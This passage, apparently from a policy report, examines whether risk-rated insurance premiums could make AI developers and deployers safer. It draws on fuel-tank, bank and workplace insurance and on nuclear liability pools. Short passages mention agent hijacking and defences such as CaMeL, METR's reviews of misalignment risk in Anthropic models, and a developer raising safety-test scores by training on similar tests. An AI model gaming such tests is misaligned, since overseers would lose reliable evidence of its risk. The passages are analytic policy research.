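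The system factor applies feature rating, since it depends on how freely the agent can act, how closely people supervise it and what safeguards the company has installed. The sector factor is higher for finance than for stock control in a shop. The accumulation factor accounts for the risk that one fault affects many policyholders at once.

Suppose an agent performs 50 million tasks a year and causes one incident per 10 million tasks, at an average cost of $2 million. Its basic expected loss is $10 million a year. A sector factor of 1.5 and an accumulation factor of 1.2 raise this to $18 million, and a profit margin of 10% brings the premium to $20 million. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. A 25% discount would save the company $5 million. If its safeguards halved the expected loss, they would prevent $9 million of harm, so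 the rating sensitivity would be a little over one half.

That would be a strong incentive compared with the other inputs, but it depends on the factors being about right. The insurer multiplies the factors, so their errors multiply too. If it set severity, probability and the accumulation factor each at twice the true value, it would charge eight times the correct premium.

Inspectors can verify some safeguards better than others. CaMeL, which keeps an agent's instructions separate from the data it reads, gives a firm guarantee that outsiders can't hijack the agent. Other defences try to recognise attacks, and a creative attacker may get past them. Trout and colleagues think insurers should charge policyholders less for using the first kind. They also prefer audits to questionnaires, which policyholders often answer wrongly, by mistake or on purpose.

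A company could still install a safeguard for the inspection and turn it off afterwards. Trout and colleagues would counter this by repeating tests about once a quarter, auditing all controls once a year and asking model providers whether customers have left content filters on. They also want insurers to offer meaningfully lower premiums to companies that give testers deeper access.

Fire insurance is a precedent for risk-rated charges. In the United States, a rating body scores each community from 0 to 105.5 on its emergency communications, fire department and water supply, and property insurers charge less where the score is higher. Fires are common enough to test whether higher scores go with smaller losses.

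Agents that do routine work may fail often enough for their risk to be measured and priced. If an agent completes 3,000 realistic tasks without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. To confirm a rate below one in 10 million with the same confidence, they would need 30 million runs without a failure, which is expensive but conceivable for short, automated tasks. For catastrophes, nobody knows how many test runs are equivalent to a year of real operation, or whether the tests include the conditions that would cause a catastrophe.

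The proposal therefore fits businesses that deploy agents much better than the developers of the underlying models. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from faults in those models for now, because three providers supply more than 80% of the market and one fault could affect thousands of policyholders. They would leave the largest dangers, such as AI-assisted biological weapons and loss of control, to separate arrangements, possibly including an insurer owned by the developers and a government guarantee. Many contributors work for insurers or brokers, which would benefit from a larger market, so their candour about where the formula stops working counts in the proposal's favour.

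### Audits and expert judgement

An Illinois law that takes effect at the start of 2027 will require independent safety compliance audits. Its other requirements are similar to California's, which include publishing a safety framework, so an audit will presumably check whether a developer complies with the law and its own framework. The result may not reflect how safe the developer is, because one that promised very little could pass easily while a more ambitious rival failed.

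A developer that can choose its auditor may choose a lenient one. Weil compares this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling securities shopped among credit-rating agencies for a favourable grade. The same problem could arise under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives that would make the largest developers hire licensed private verifiers. Weil would have insurers assess the risk instead, because they lose money if they underestimate it. But Weil accepts that this argument fails for the worst catastrophes. An insurer that could never pay for such a catastrophe has no more at stake than an auditor, so the risk is unlikely to affect the premium it charges.

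The best evidence of how well experts can judge a developer comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. METR accepts no payment for this work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 report that misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"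 and were not confident that METR's methods would detect a higher risk.

Calling the risk "low" would not help an insurer much. A yearly chance of 0.5% and one of 2% could both count as low, but one premium should be four times the other. If a developer is safe mainly because its models can't yet do much damage, the insurer also has little reason to give a discount for safeguards and should expect to raise the premium with each new model.

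In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had much closer access for its next project, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and spent about 11 weeks working with internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, but even with this access, METR's own researchers disagreed about parts of the evidence.

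Outsiders cannot fully check this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. An insurer could see such evidence if it promised secrecy. But rival insurers could not use the evidence to offer a better price, and a developer that thought its competitor's rating was too generous could not challenge it.

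Experts may be better at judging a developer's evidence than at estimating its risk. When METR (2026) first reviewed Anthropic's February report, it found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes, and METR issued an updated review. An insurer could use such judgments to charge more when a developer fails to show that its risk is low, which Weil describes as a tax on opacity. The developer could lower its premium by letting outsiders see more, but it might also do so by hiring people who write persuasive reports. The insurer would therefore need assessors who could distinguish good evidence from persuasive writing.

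Risk rating also requires assessors to compare developers, but most of METR's reviews cover a single company each. One exception is its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. Comparisons will be harder if each developer negotiates its own terms. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

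Insurers could easily afford assessments on Apollo's scale (two years of one person's work), but they have no tested way to turn an expert's report into a probability.

### When only some safety work earns a discount

Even an accurate measure can do harm if it covers only part of what matters. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the case of a worker who divides effort between two tasks when the employer can measure only one. A bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the other. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

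A hypothetical developer has 100 safety engineers. It starts with 50 working on safeguards that the insurer can test and 50 investigating strange behaviour that no test covers. Each engineer prevents $500,000 of expected harm a year in the first group and $1 million in the second, for a total of $75 million a year.

The insurer now offers an accurate discount of $500,000 for each engineer's worth of tested safeguards. The developer moves the whole team to that work, which prevents only $50 million of harm. Expected harm rises by $25 million, but the premium falls by $25 million because the insurer sees better safeguards.

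The developer might hire more engineers instead of moving the ones it has. The two kinds of work may also support each other. Weil argues that tighter security, stronger containment and closer monitoring reduce both ordinary losses and catastrophic risk, and points to a breach in July 2026 in which OpenAI's safeguards and containment failed. His argument seems right for containment but is less convincing for research into whether a model has hidden aims, which may prevent few ordinary claims and is hard for an insurer to score.

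Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better with a weaker bonus, or even a fixed wage, when the unmeasured task is important enough. By the same logic, an insurer might set its rating sensitivity below one. But a fixed wage works only if the worker has some other reason to do the job well, and full cover at a flat premium gives a developer no financial reason to reduce its risk.

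A large deductible can give a developer a reason to do safety work that its insurer can't measure. A developer that must pay the first $2 billion of any loss gains from every precaution that makes a loss less likely, even one an inspector can't see. The insurer can then give modest discounts for the safeguards it is confident it can measure. This suits a developer with tens of billions of dollars, but one with $1 billion could not pay such a deductible, so it would still gain too little from its unmeasured safety work.

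## What happened when charges were tied to risk: fuel tanks, banks and workplaces

Many petrol stations, banks and employers pay charges that depend on how risky they are, and economists have tested whether this makes them safer. Leaks, bank failures and injuries happen often enough to count, so risk rating is much more likely to work in these industries than for AI catastrophes. The results are encouraging for fuel tanks, fairly encouraging for banks and mixed for workplaces, where some employers find it easier to hide injuries than to prevent them.

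### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Until about 1990, nearly all underground fuel tanks in the United States had a single wall of bare steel, which rusts. Leaking fuel can contaminate drinking water, and cleaning up a large leak can cost more than a small petrol station will ever earn, so many station owners were judgment-proof (unable to pay for the damage they caused). In 1988 the federal government began requiring owners to prove they could pay for a leak, usually by buying at least $1 million of insurance or by joining a state fund with similar cover.

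Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up almost identical funds. Tank owners paid a flat fee, typically about $100 a year for each tank, and a tax on petrol covered most of the cost. By the mid-1990s claims had made the funds in Michigan and Illinois insolvent. Illinois raised its petrol tax and kept its fund running. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to find private insurance.

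*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks. The tank owners had no real choice of insurer, unlike the drivers who volunteered for monitoring, so the results can't simply reflect safer owners picking private insurers. Nearly all owners joined a state fund where one existed, because taxpayers bore most of the cost, and Michigan had no fund after 1995.

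Private insurers based premiums mainly on a tank's age and construction. In 2004 Zurich, a large insurer, charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. It also added 10% to 20% if the site had leaked before, so it combined feature rating with some experience rating.

These prices gave owners a financial reason to replace old tanks and buy safer ones. An owner with three single-walled tanks, each 25 years old, could save about $3,300 a year by replacing them. Making the $100,000 replacement a year earlier would cost about $2,700, so it was cheaper not to wait. A rust-proof, double-walled tank would cost up to $3,000 extra but save premiums worth $5,300 over its life. Neither step would have reduced the flat fee that an owner paid in Illinois.

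The table shows how many sites per 100 had a leak or spill each year, counting sites that had closed.

| State | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, largely because federal rules made owners upgrade or close their old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that this extra drop amounts to about 3,200 prevented leaks in eight years. At $125,000 per clean-up, that saved about $400 million.

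That estimate assumes that, without private insurance, Michigan's rate would have fallen by as many leaks per 100 sites as the rate in Illinois. But Michigan's rate started higher, so it had further to fall. If we instead assume the same percentage fall as in Illinois, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect for a change in who sold the insurance and how they priced it.

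### How station owners responded

From 1990 to 2003, the share of stations in operation fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois. But the stations that closed in Michigan had leaked more often while they were open, at a rate of about 18 leaks per 100 stations a year, compared with 10 in Illinois. This difference explains about half of Michigan's extra improvement.

The other half came from stations that stayed open throughout. Their yearly leak rate fell from 8.1 to 3.5 per 100 in Michigan, and from 6.3 to 3.7 in Illinois. Michigan's stations also cut the number of tanks they used by 16%, while the number in Illinois hardly changed. The average Michigan station had one tank over 20 years old both before and after 1995, while the number of such tanks per station in Illinois rose by 31%.

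Owners might also have concealed leaks, since a leak raised a private premium but not the state fee. Yin and colleagues doubt that this explains the result. An owner who failed to report a leak faced a fine of $11,000 a day, and inspectors visited 30% to 40% of sites each year in both Michigan and Illinois. Buyers normally tested the soil before they bought a station, and regulators required an inspection whenever an owner removed a tank. But no direct count of concealed leaks exists, so the study can't rule them out.

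The effect of risk rating is harder to isolate because Michigan's owners moved from a heavily subsidised flat fee to an unsubsidised risk-rated premium, which made insurance more expensive on average as well as more sensitive to risk. Some insurers also turned down the worst tanks. In 1997 one would not cover a station with three unprotected steel tanks from 1975, while two others quoted $3,800 and $5,610 a year. A refusal works more like a safety rule than a price, and the study can't separate the effects of refusals and prices.

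Some of Michigan's improvement would probably have happened anyway, but later. The number of open stations in Illinois dropped abruptly in 1999, just after the federal deadline for old tanks, while Michigan had no such drop. Michigan station owners seem to have closed or upgraded their worst tanks before the deadline because their premiums were already high. Acting earlier prevented leaks, but Michigan's advantage over Illinois might have shrunk later.

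The study also relies on a change in a single state. Its margins of error account for mistakes in the records, but not for other events in Michigan after 1995 that might have affected leaks. Nine more states had closed their funds to new claims by 2007, and Yin and colleagues urged researchers to check whether leaks fell there too.

Tank age is an unusually good basis for a premium. Steel takes years to rust through, and in a study of several hundred Californian sites, more than 75% of leaks came from tanks or pipes over 15 years old. Insurers can usually check a tank's age in installation records, and the owner can lower it only by replacing the tank, which reduces the risk of a leak. Most measures of safety are easier to improve without reducing the risk. For example, an AI developer could raise its models' scores on an insurer's safety tests by training them on similar tests.

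### Three decades of charging banks by risk

The FDIC charged all American banks the same rate for deposit insurance for nearly 60 years. After many banks failed in the 1980s, Congress told it to charge riskier banks more. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) describes how the agency did so and how often it had to change the method.

From 1993, the FDIC sorted banks into nine groups based on their capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything) and a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5 that examiners give each bank. The table shows four of the groups, with premiums in cents per $100 of deposits. The failure rates come from data for 1985 to 2000, so they partly show how the groups would have done before the system existed.

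| Group | Failed within five years | Premium in 1993 | Premium in 1997–2006 | Premium in 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised, rated 1 or 2 | 0.8% | 23 | 0 | 5 to 7 |
| Adequately capitalised, rated 3 | 5.5% | 29 | 10 | 10 |
| Well capitalised, rated 4 or 5 | 6.8% | 29 | 17 | 28 |
| Undercapitalised, rated 4 or 5 | 28.8% | 31 | 27 | 43 |

The groups sorted banks well by risk, but the first premiums barely reflected the differences. Banks in the worst group failed about 37 times as often as those in the best group but paid only 35% more. Suppose the FDIC loses $10 per $100 of deposits when a bank fails. A bank that moved from the worst group to the best would reduce the FDIC's expected annual loss by about 56 cents per $100 of deposits, but its premium would fall by only 8 cents, a rating sensitivity of about 14%.

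The FDIC did this because its fund was nearly empty and most of the money to refill it had to come from healthy banks, since most banks were healthy. It also worried that an accurate premium could push a weak bank into failure, which would cost the fund far more than the premium brought in. A government that charged AI developers by risk might face the same problem with a dangerous developer that was short of cash.

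A 1996 law then barred the FDIC from charging banks in the best group while its fund held at least 1.25% of insured deposits. For about ten years, roughly 95% of banks paid nothing. A bank in the best group could make riskier loans without paying more, as long as it stayed in the group. The FDIC (2001) told Congress that a key flaw in the system was that premiums did not reflect risk. By 2005, more than 1,100 new banks with $262 billion in deposits had never paid a premium.

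Congress lifted the ban in 2006, and the FDIC began to charge every bank again the next year. It now used financial ratios to rank banks within the best group, but premiums for the safest and riskiest banks in that group still differed by only 2 cents. In the financial crisis that followed, the riskiest quarter of the group failed about nine times as often as the safest quarter. The FDIC had identified many of the riskier banks in advance but charged them almost the same as the others.

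In 2009 the FDIC widened the gap to 4 cents and added surcharges for kinds of funding that make a failure more expensive. In 2011 it introduced scorecards for large banks, intended to raise a bank's premium when it takes a risk rather than years later, when the losses arrive. In 2016 it revised the formula for small banks, using data from hundreds of failures.

To test the 2016 formula, the FDIC applied it to earlier years and scored how well it separated the small banks that failed within three years from those that survived. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For 2006, just before the crisis, the old method scored 0.35 and the new one 0.70. For 2010, both scored above 0.93. The old method therefore worked well only after the crisis had exposed the weak banks, when higher premiums could do little to prevent their failures. The 2006 score somewhat overstates the new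 formula's accuracy, because the FDIC built the formula with data from the same crisis.

### Whether banks took less risk

The best evidence that risk-based premiums change what banks do, rather than only tracking their risk, comes from *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard* (Shoukry, 2024). Shoukry, an economist at the FDIC, studied an accident of timing in the mid-1990s, when the FDIC ran one insurance fund mainly for banks and another mainly for thrifts, which had traditionally specialised in home loans.

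Both funds charged between 23 and 31 cents until 1995, when the bank fund reached its legal target and the FDIC cut that fund's premiums. By 1996 its safest members paid nothing and its riskiest paid 27 cents. The thrift fund reached its target later, so its members kept paying the old rates until the end of 1996. For six quarters, very similar institutions paid different premiums for the same risk and could not simply switch funds. In 1996 a member of the bank fund could save 27 cents by moving from the riskiest group to the safest, while a member of the thrift fund could save only 8.

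Risky members of the bank fund were more likely than risky members of the thrift fund to move into a cheaper group during this period. Safe members of the bank fund were less likely than safe members of the thrift fund to move into a more expensive one. These differences appeared during the six quarters or just before them, when banks could already anticipate the change, and were mostly absent at other times.

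This is good evidence that banks respond to steeper prices, but a bank that moves to a cheaper group has not necessarily become less likely to fail. The groups depend on capital and examiners' ratings, so a bank just below a threshold could move up with a small change. Lower premiums also left members of the bank fund with more profit. A bank that kept the extra profit would have more capital, which could move it to a cheaper group even if it lent as before. This effect is probably smaller for the riskiest banks, because their premiums fell the least.

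Shoukry estimates that the higher premiums lowered thrift-fund members' yearly return on assets by about 0.165 percentage points relative to similar members of the bank fund. That was a fifth of what thrift-fund members had been earning. Shoukry found no sign that banks could make up such a loss by taking more risk, and concludes that fairly small differences in premiums may be enough to discourage risk-taking.

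But institutions also looked for ways to pay less without becoming safer. Members of the thrift fund replaced some of their deposits with loans from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which are government-sponsored lenders, because the FDIC charged no premiums on those loans. They also held less cash and lent more. This brought in income to offset the premiums but left them less able to meet sudden withdrawals.

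Some used a loophole in the rules on deposit sales. When an institution with deposits in both funds sold deposits to another, the seller's thrift-fund deposits could fall by more than the buyer's rose. Home Savings of America sold more than $8 billion of deposits in mid-1995. Its thrift-fund deposits fell by about $7 billion that year, but the buyer's rose by only about $3 billion after the sale. About $4 billion appears to have moved to the cheaper fund, which would have saved the two companies roughly $9 million a year in premiums at the lowest rates.

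The FDIC made one of these escapes harder in 2011, when it began charging banks on nearly everything they owe, so a bank no longer saves premiums by replacing deposits with other borrowing. Garnett and colleagues cite a Bank for International Settlements study that found American banks then went back to relying more on domestic deposits. The study found no such shift at foreign banks' US branches, which the change did not affect.

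There is less evidence from other countries. Shoukry mentions cross-country studies in which deposit insurance encouraged risk-taking less where premiums depended on risk. The countries with risk-based premiums may also have had better bank supervisors, and it is difficult to separate the two effects.

Risk-based premiums are nevertheless spreading. According to IADI's *Deposit Insurance in 2026* (2026), the share of deposit insurers that vary their premiums between banks rose from 43% in 2013 to 62% in 2024. India planned to start in the 2026–27 financial year, according to Drishti IAS's *Risk-Based Deposit Insurance Framework for Banks* (2025), so it is too early for useful results there. The Philippines still charges every bank one-fifth of 1% of its deposits, but its insurer has asked the World Bank to study risk-based premiums as a way to discourage risky investments, as Inquirer's *Insured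 deposits up 41% as coverage doubled* reports. The trend suggests that governments find such premiums practical and perhaps fairer, but it provides little evidence on whether they make banks safer.

### Workplace injuries and hidden claims

Workers' compensation pays an injured employee's medical bills and part of the lost wages, whoever was at fault. Most American employers must carry this insurance, and it is the largest and oldest test of experience rating. An insurer starts with a standard rate for the employer's type of work and multiplies it by a modifier, which usually depends on about three years of the employer's own claims. A builder with a standard premium of $500,000 pays $400,000 if its modifier is 0.8 and $600,000 if its modifier is 1.2.

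The modifier affects large employers much more than small ones, because large employers have enough claims to indicate their risk. Very small employers often pay the standard rate whatever their record. Researchers have used this difference to test whether experience rating improves safety. In the 1980s the economist John Ruser studied what happened when US states paid injured workers more generous benefits. Claims usually rise when benefits do, partly because workers have more reason to file. Ruser found that injury rates rose less in larger firms, as we would expect if experience rating pushed those firms to prevent injuries.

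In a 2007 systematic review, Emile Tompa and colleagues found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries. The evidence was stronger for fines and citations that inspectors had actually imposed on a firm. A later RAND study found that small employers in California had fewer claims once they became subject to experience rating.

But most of this research counts claims, and an employer can reduce claims without reducing injuries. Suppose a claim would add $20,000 to an employer's premiums over the next few years. The employer could prevent the injury by spending $15,000 on a guard for a dangerous machine. It could also wait for the injury, pay a $1,500 doctor's bill itself and persuade the worker not to file a claim. Both choices avoid the $20,000 increase, but hiding the injury costs $13,500 less.

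In many US states, the workers' compensation premium formula counts only 30% of a claim if the worker needs treatment but doesn't miss enough work to receive lost wages. An employer can therefore legally save money by bringing an injured worker back quickly to do lighter tasks. This may help the worker recover, or it may just make a serious injury look minor.

Employers seem to use all of these methods. Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon surveyed firms in Quebec and reported in 2002 that experience rating led them to put more effort into both safety and managing claims, including contesting them. In a US Government Accountability Office survey published in 2009, more than a third of occupational health practitioners said they had been pressured to undertreat workers to hide or play down an injury. That survey concerned official safety records, but the office named fear of higher workers'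 compensation costs as one reason employers under-report injuries.

Researchers in Canada have examined claim suppression more directly. The legal scholar Harry Arthurs reviewed Ontario's compensation system in 2012 and concluded that some employers were almost certainly suppressing claims to improve their ratings. Arthurs recommended that the province give up experience rating unless it was willing to police suppression firmly. In 2020 a study by Prism Economics and Analysis for British Columbia's compensation board estimated that employers suppressed claims for about 4% to 13% of work injuries. If experience rating cut reported claims by 10%, suppression on that scale could explain much of the fall.

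Deaths are a better test because employers can rarely hide them. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that deaths at work in the United States would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. They attributed this to the cost of claims to employers. But their estimate compares having workers' compensation with not having it, so it doesn't show how many of those lives a flat premium would have saved.

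Risk-based premiums probably worked better for fuel tanks because insurers charged mostly for what they could inspect. A past leak added at most 20% to Zurich's premium, but an old single-walled tank could cost ten times as much to insure as a new double-walled one. An owner who hid a leak would still have paid the high premium for an old tank, whereas an employer who hides an injury can avoid most of the penalty in workers' compensation.

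### Which of these conditions AI development meets

Risk rating worked best where insurers could observe the hazard, where there were many payers, and where the steps that lowered a payer's charge also reduced the danger. Michigan had about 26,000 tank sites and well over 1,000 leaks a year in the early 1990s, so insurers could learn quickly which tanks leaked. The FDIC could compare more than 12,000 banks and thrifts, and a bank could lower its premium by raising more capital, which makes it less likely to fail.

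AI development has only a handful of leading firms and no record of catastrophes. Inspectors can see some hazards, such as poor security for model weights, but they have no single measure like tank age that predicts most losses and that a developer can't improve without becoming safer. An insurer that based premiums mainly on reported incidents would be following the workers' compensation model, but with far fewer events to learn from and much more at stake in each report.

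A price that depends on what developers do is the easiest of the three conditions to create, because a government could require one. The FDIC's experience suggests that the price would need to rise more steeply with risk than the first officials to set it would like, and that developers would try to exploit every gap in how risk was measured. It is harder to supply the other two conditions, enough payers and enough losses. Businesses that deploy AI agents come closer to Michigan's petrol stations in both respects. For the companies that build the most powerful models, the nearest precedent is probably the FDIC's rough grouping of banks in 1993, and even that was based on well over a thousand bank failures.

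## Nuclear insurance: rated premiums below, equal charges above

US nuclear insurance is the closest established insurance market to the one AI developers may need. It covers a small number of companies, which federal law requires to buy the cover, against disasters that almost never happen, so insurers have had few failures to learn from. The worst accident at a US commercial plant, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost them about $71 million.

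The Price-Anderson Act created the US nuclear insurance system in 1957. The owner of a large reactor must carry as much liability cover as private insurers will sell, currently $500 million per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess. Premiums for the first layer of cover are partly risk-rated, while the charge for the second is the same for each reactor, so the system includes both of the approaches that a government might use for AI.

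### What the first layer charges for

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, is the only seller of the first layer. Each member takes a fixed share of every policy, so no single company pays a $500 million claim alone. The average annual premium in 2025 was about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor. At that rate, a site's premiums would add up to one full claim in about 455 years.

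ANI can't calculate that price from past losses, because there have been too few. ANI's underwriters rely mainly on judgement, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress for the NRC. They compare reactors by type, use, size, location, containment and operating history. Size and location usually matter most, since a release from a large reactor near a city would do more harm. An owner can't change either once the plant is built. Much of the variation in premiums can therefore influence what companies build, and where, but not how carefully they run it.

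The owner can improve a reactor's operating history. ANI compares each reactor's radioactive releases, regulatory record and abnormal events with those of the other reactors it insures, and gives a credit or adds a charge based on the comparison. According to Trout, ANI's engineers also inspect each site and set an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the base premium.

The value of a good rating is hard to establish. By some accounts, premiums differ between plants by up to about 40%, but neither Arceneaux and colleagues nor Trout gives a figure in describing the adjustment, so the 40% is best treated as unconfirmed. On the average premium for a single reactor, it would come to $440,000 a year, less than half of what a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns in a day selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour.

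ANI's refunds reduce the reward further. ANI holds about three quarters of each premium in reserve for ten years, then returns part of it depending on claims across the industry. In 2018 it returned about 92% of the reserve from 2008. At that rate, if ANI divides refunds in proportion to what each plant paid, a plant with a $440,000 surcharge would get back about $304,000 of it. The plant's own claims would have little effect on its refund, because all policyholders share the cost of claims.

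ANI charges all plants the same premium where it sees no useful difference between them. In 2019, every reactor paid $67,000 for a separate policy that covers workers' injury claims against companies other than their employer.

### Equal shares after a large accident

The second layer costs almost nothing until there is an accident. If damages exceed $500 million, each reactor's operator owes a retrospective premium, which is charged after the loss. The most an operator can owe per reactor for one accident is about $158 million, plus a surcharge of up to 5% if the money runs short. With 95 reactors taking part, the second layer would provide about $15 billion, and the two layers and the surcharge together would provide about $16.3 billion.

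Under the policy wording reproduced by eCFR, each reactor's charge is the excess damage multiplied by its share of the total maximum premiums. Since the maximum is the same for every reactor, each pays one ninety-fifth of the excess, including the reactor that had the accident.

| Damage to the public | Paid by the first layer | Owed by each of the 95 reactors | Left for Congress to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
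| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $2 billion | $500 million | $15.8 million | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $90 billion | $500 million | $165.9 million | $73.7 billion |

Owners would pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so the largest bill would take seven years to collect. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that this cap protects owners but could delay payments to victims. No accident has triggered the second layer.

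The charge is equal per reactor, so a company with 20 reactors could owe more than $3 billion. The amount a company owes therefore depends on what counts as a reactor. Six small reactors of 120 megawatts each at one plant count as one, so their combined charge would be up to $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million. Reactors below 100 megawatts are outside the second layer. An equal charge on AI developers would raise the same problem, because a government would have to choose whether to count companies, models or data centres.

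An owner can't leave the second layer by running a safer plant, and this prevents adverse selection. The owner of Pilgrim, a plant in Massachusetts, applied to withdraw only after the plant had shut down for good and its fuel had been removed from the reactor, according to the NRC's *Holtec Pilgrim, LLC; Holtec Decommissioning International, LLC; Pilgrim Nuclear Power Station*.

### Why operators watch one another

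Suppose each reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of an accident large enough to require a $158 million payment for each of the 95 reactors. If one owner halves the risk at its reactor, the expected payment for that reactor falls by only $7,900 a year, while expected payments for the other 94 fall by a total of about $743,000. The rating sensitivity of the second layer is therefore about 1%.

If the other 94 reactors halved their risk instead, the first would save $743,000 without doing anything. This charge therefore gives each owner a much larger stake in its peers' safety than in its own. But an owner that paid to inspect the others would keep only a small part of the benefit, so the owners need to share the cost of inspection.

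They have done so since 1979 through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced operators to examine each plant. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the utilities gave INPO ample authority to press individual members for changes. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) describes a case in which a utility did not heed INPO's warnings. INPO took the warnings to the utility's board and to the NRC, which led to the removal of senior executives.

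Devanney, a critic of American nuclear regulation, credits the equal charge with creating INPO, arguing that Three Mile Island made owners realise they were insuring one another. The timing only partly supports this. Congress had created the second layer in 1975, four years before the accident, but in 1979 owners could be charged at most $5 million per reactor. They probably had more to fear from a public backlash or a regulator that closed their plants. Congress raised the maximum to $63 million in 1988, when INPO was already well established, so the larger charge may have helped sustain peer monitoring but can't have started it.

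### The owners' own insurer

An accident can also ruin the plant itself. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring owners to insure the cost of stabilising and cleaning up a damaged site, now for at least $1.06 billion. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the utilities, sells this cover, and it requires its members to belong to INPO. So in effect, an American plant can't operate without accepting inspection by its peers, even though no law requires it to join INPO.

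Because NEIL is linked to INPO, peer judgements clearly affect whether a plant can get cover, but their effect on the price is less clear. INPO generally keeps its grades private, and there is no good public evidence of how much a grade changes a plant's premium, although people often assume that a better grade lowers it.

NEIL can also demand more money from members after a bad year, but unlike Price-Anderson, it limits the extra charge to a multiple of each member's own premium. NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2001) for the South Texas Project set a premium of $1,323,600 and allowed an extra charge of up to five times that amount, or $6,618,000. AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, describes a right, never used, to collect ten times a member's annual premium. At that multiple, a $100,000 safety surcharge on a member's premium would also raise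 the most it could owe later by $1 million. To make sure members could pay, NEIL requires an investment-grade credit rating or collateral.

The two insurers also share risk. In 2019 ANI passed 27% of its liability exposure to NEIL, the utilities' own mutual, so the utilities were bearing that share of the first layer themselves. NEIL's engineers, who advise members on preventing losses, therefore have a reason to care about harm outside the plant too.

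### Whether prices made reactors safer

The most direct evidence concerns how well ANI's prices track risk. Trout reports that the Engineering Rating Factor correlates with the NRC's assessments of plants and with an INPO safety index. But ANI considers a plant's regulatory record when it adjusts the premium, so some of the agreement with the NRC is automatic. The correlation with INPO's index is more informative, although it could arise even if premiums changed nothing, because insurers and peers could notice the same problems.

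The insurers also seem to have judged the average risk fairly well. Trout cites a 1981 study, which calculated that premiums implied serious core damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. The leading official estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years, but a 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' figure was closer. The premiums in the 1981 study might already have reflected the Three Mile Island accident, but Arceneaux and colleagues report that prices rose only modestly after it. This is encouraging for AI insurers, who will also have to set prices without much data. But it doesn't show that they could tell one developer from another, which they would need to do for premiums to reward care.

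Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power*, presents evidence that premiums are related to measures of nuclear safety. Gudgel's earlier dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), concludes that insurance can make firms safer. This is a broader claim than saying risk-rated prices make firms safer, because it covers everything an insurer does, including inspections, advice and conditions of cover.

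Isolating the effect of premiums would require something like the comparison of fuel tanks in Michigan and Illinois, which nuclear power lacks. After the 1979 accident, the NRC tightened its rules, INPO began its inspections and owners became much better at keeping plants running. American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Reliable plants may well be safer, but they also earn more, so owners had a strong reason to improve reliability regardless of their premiums.

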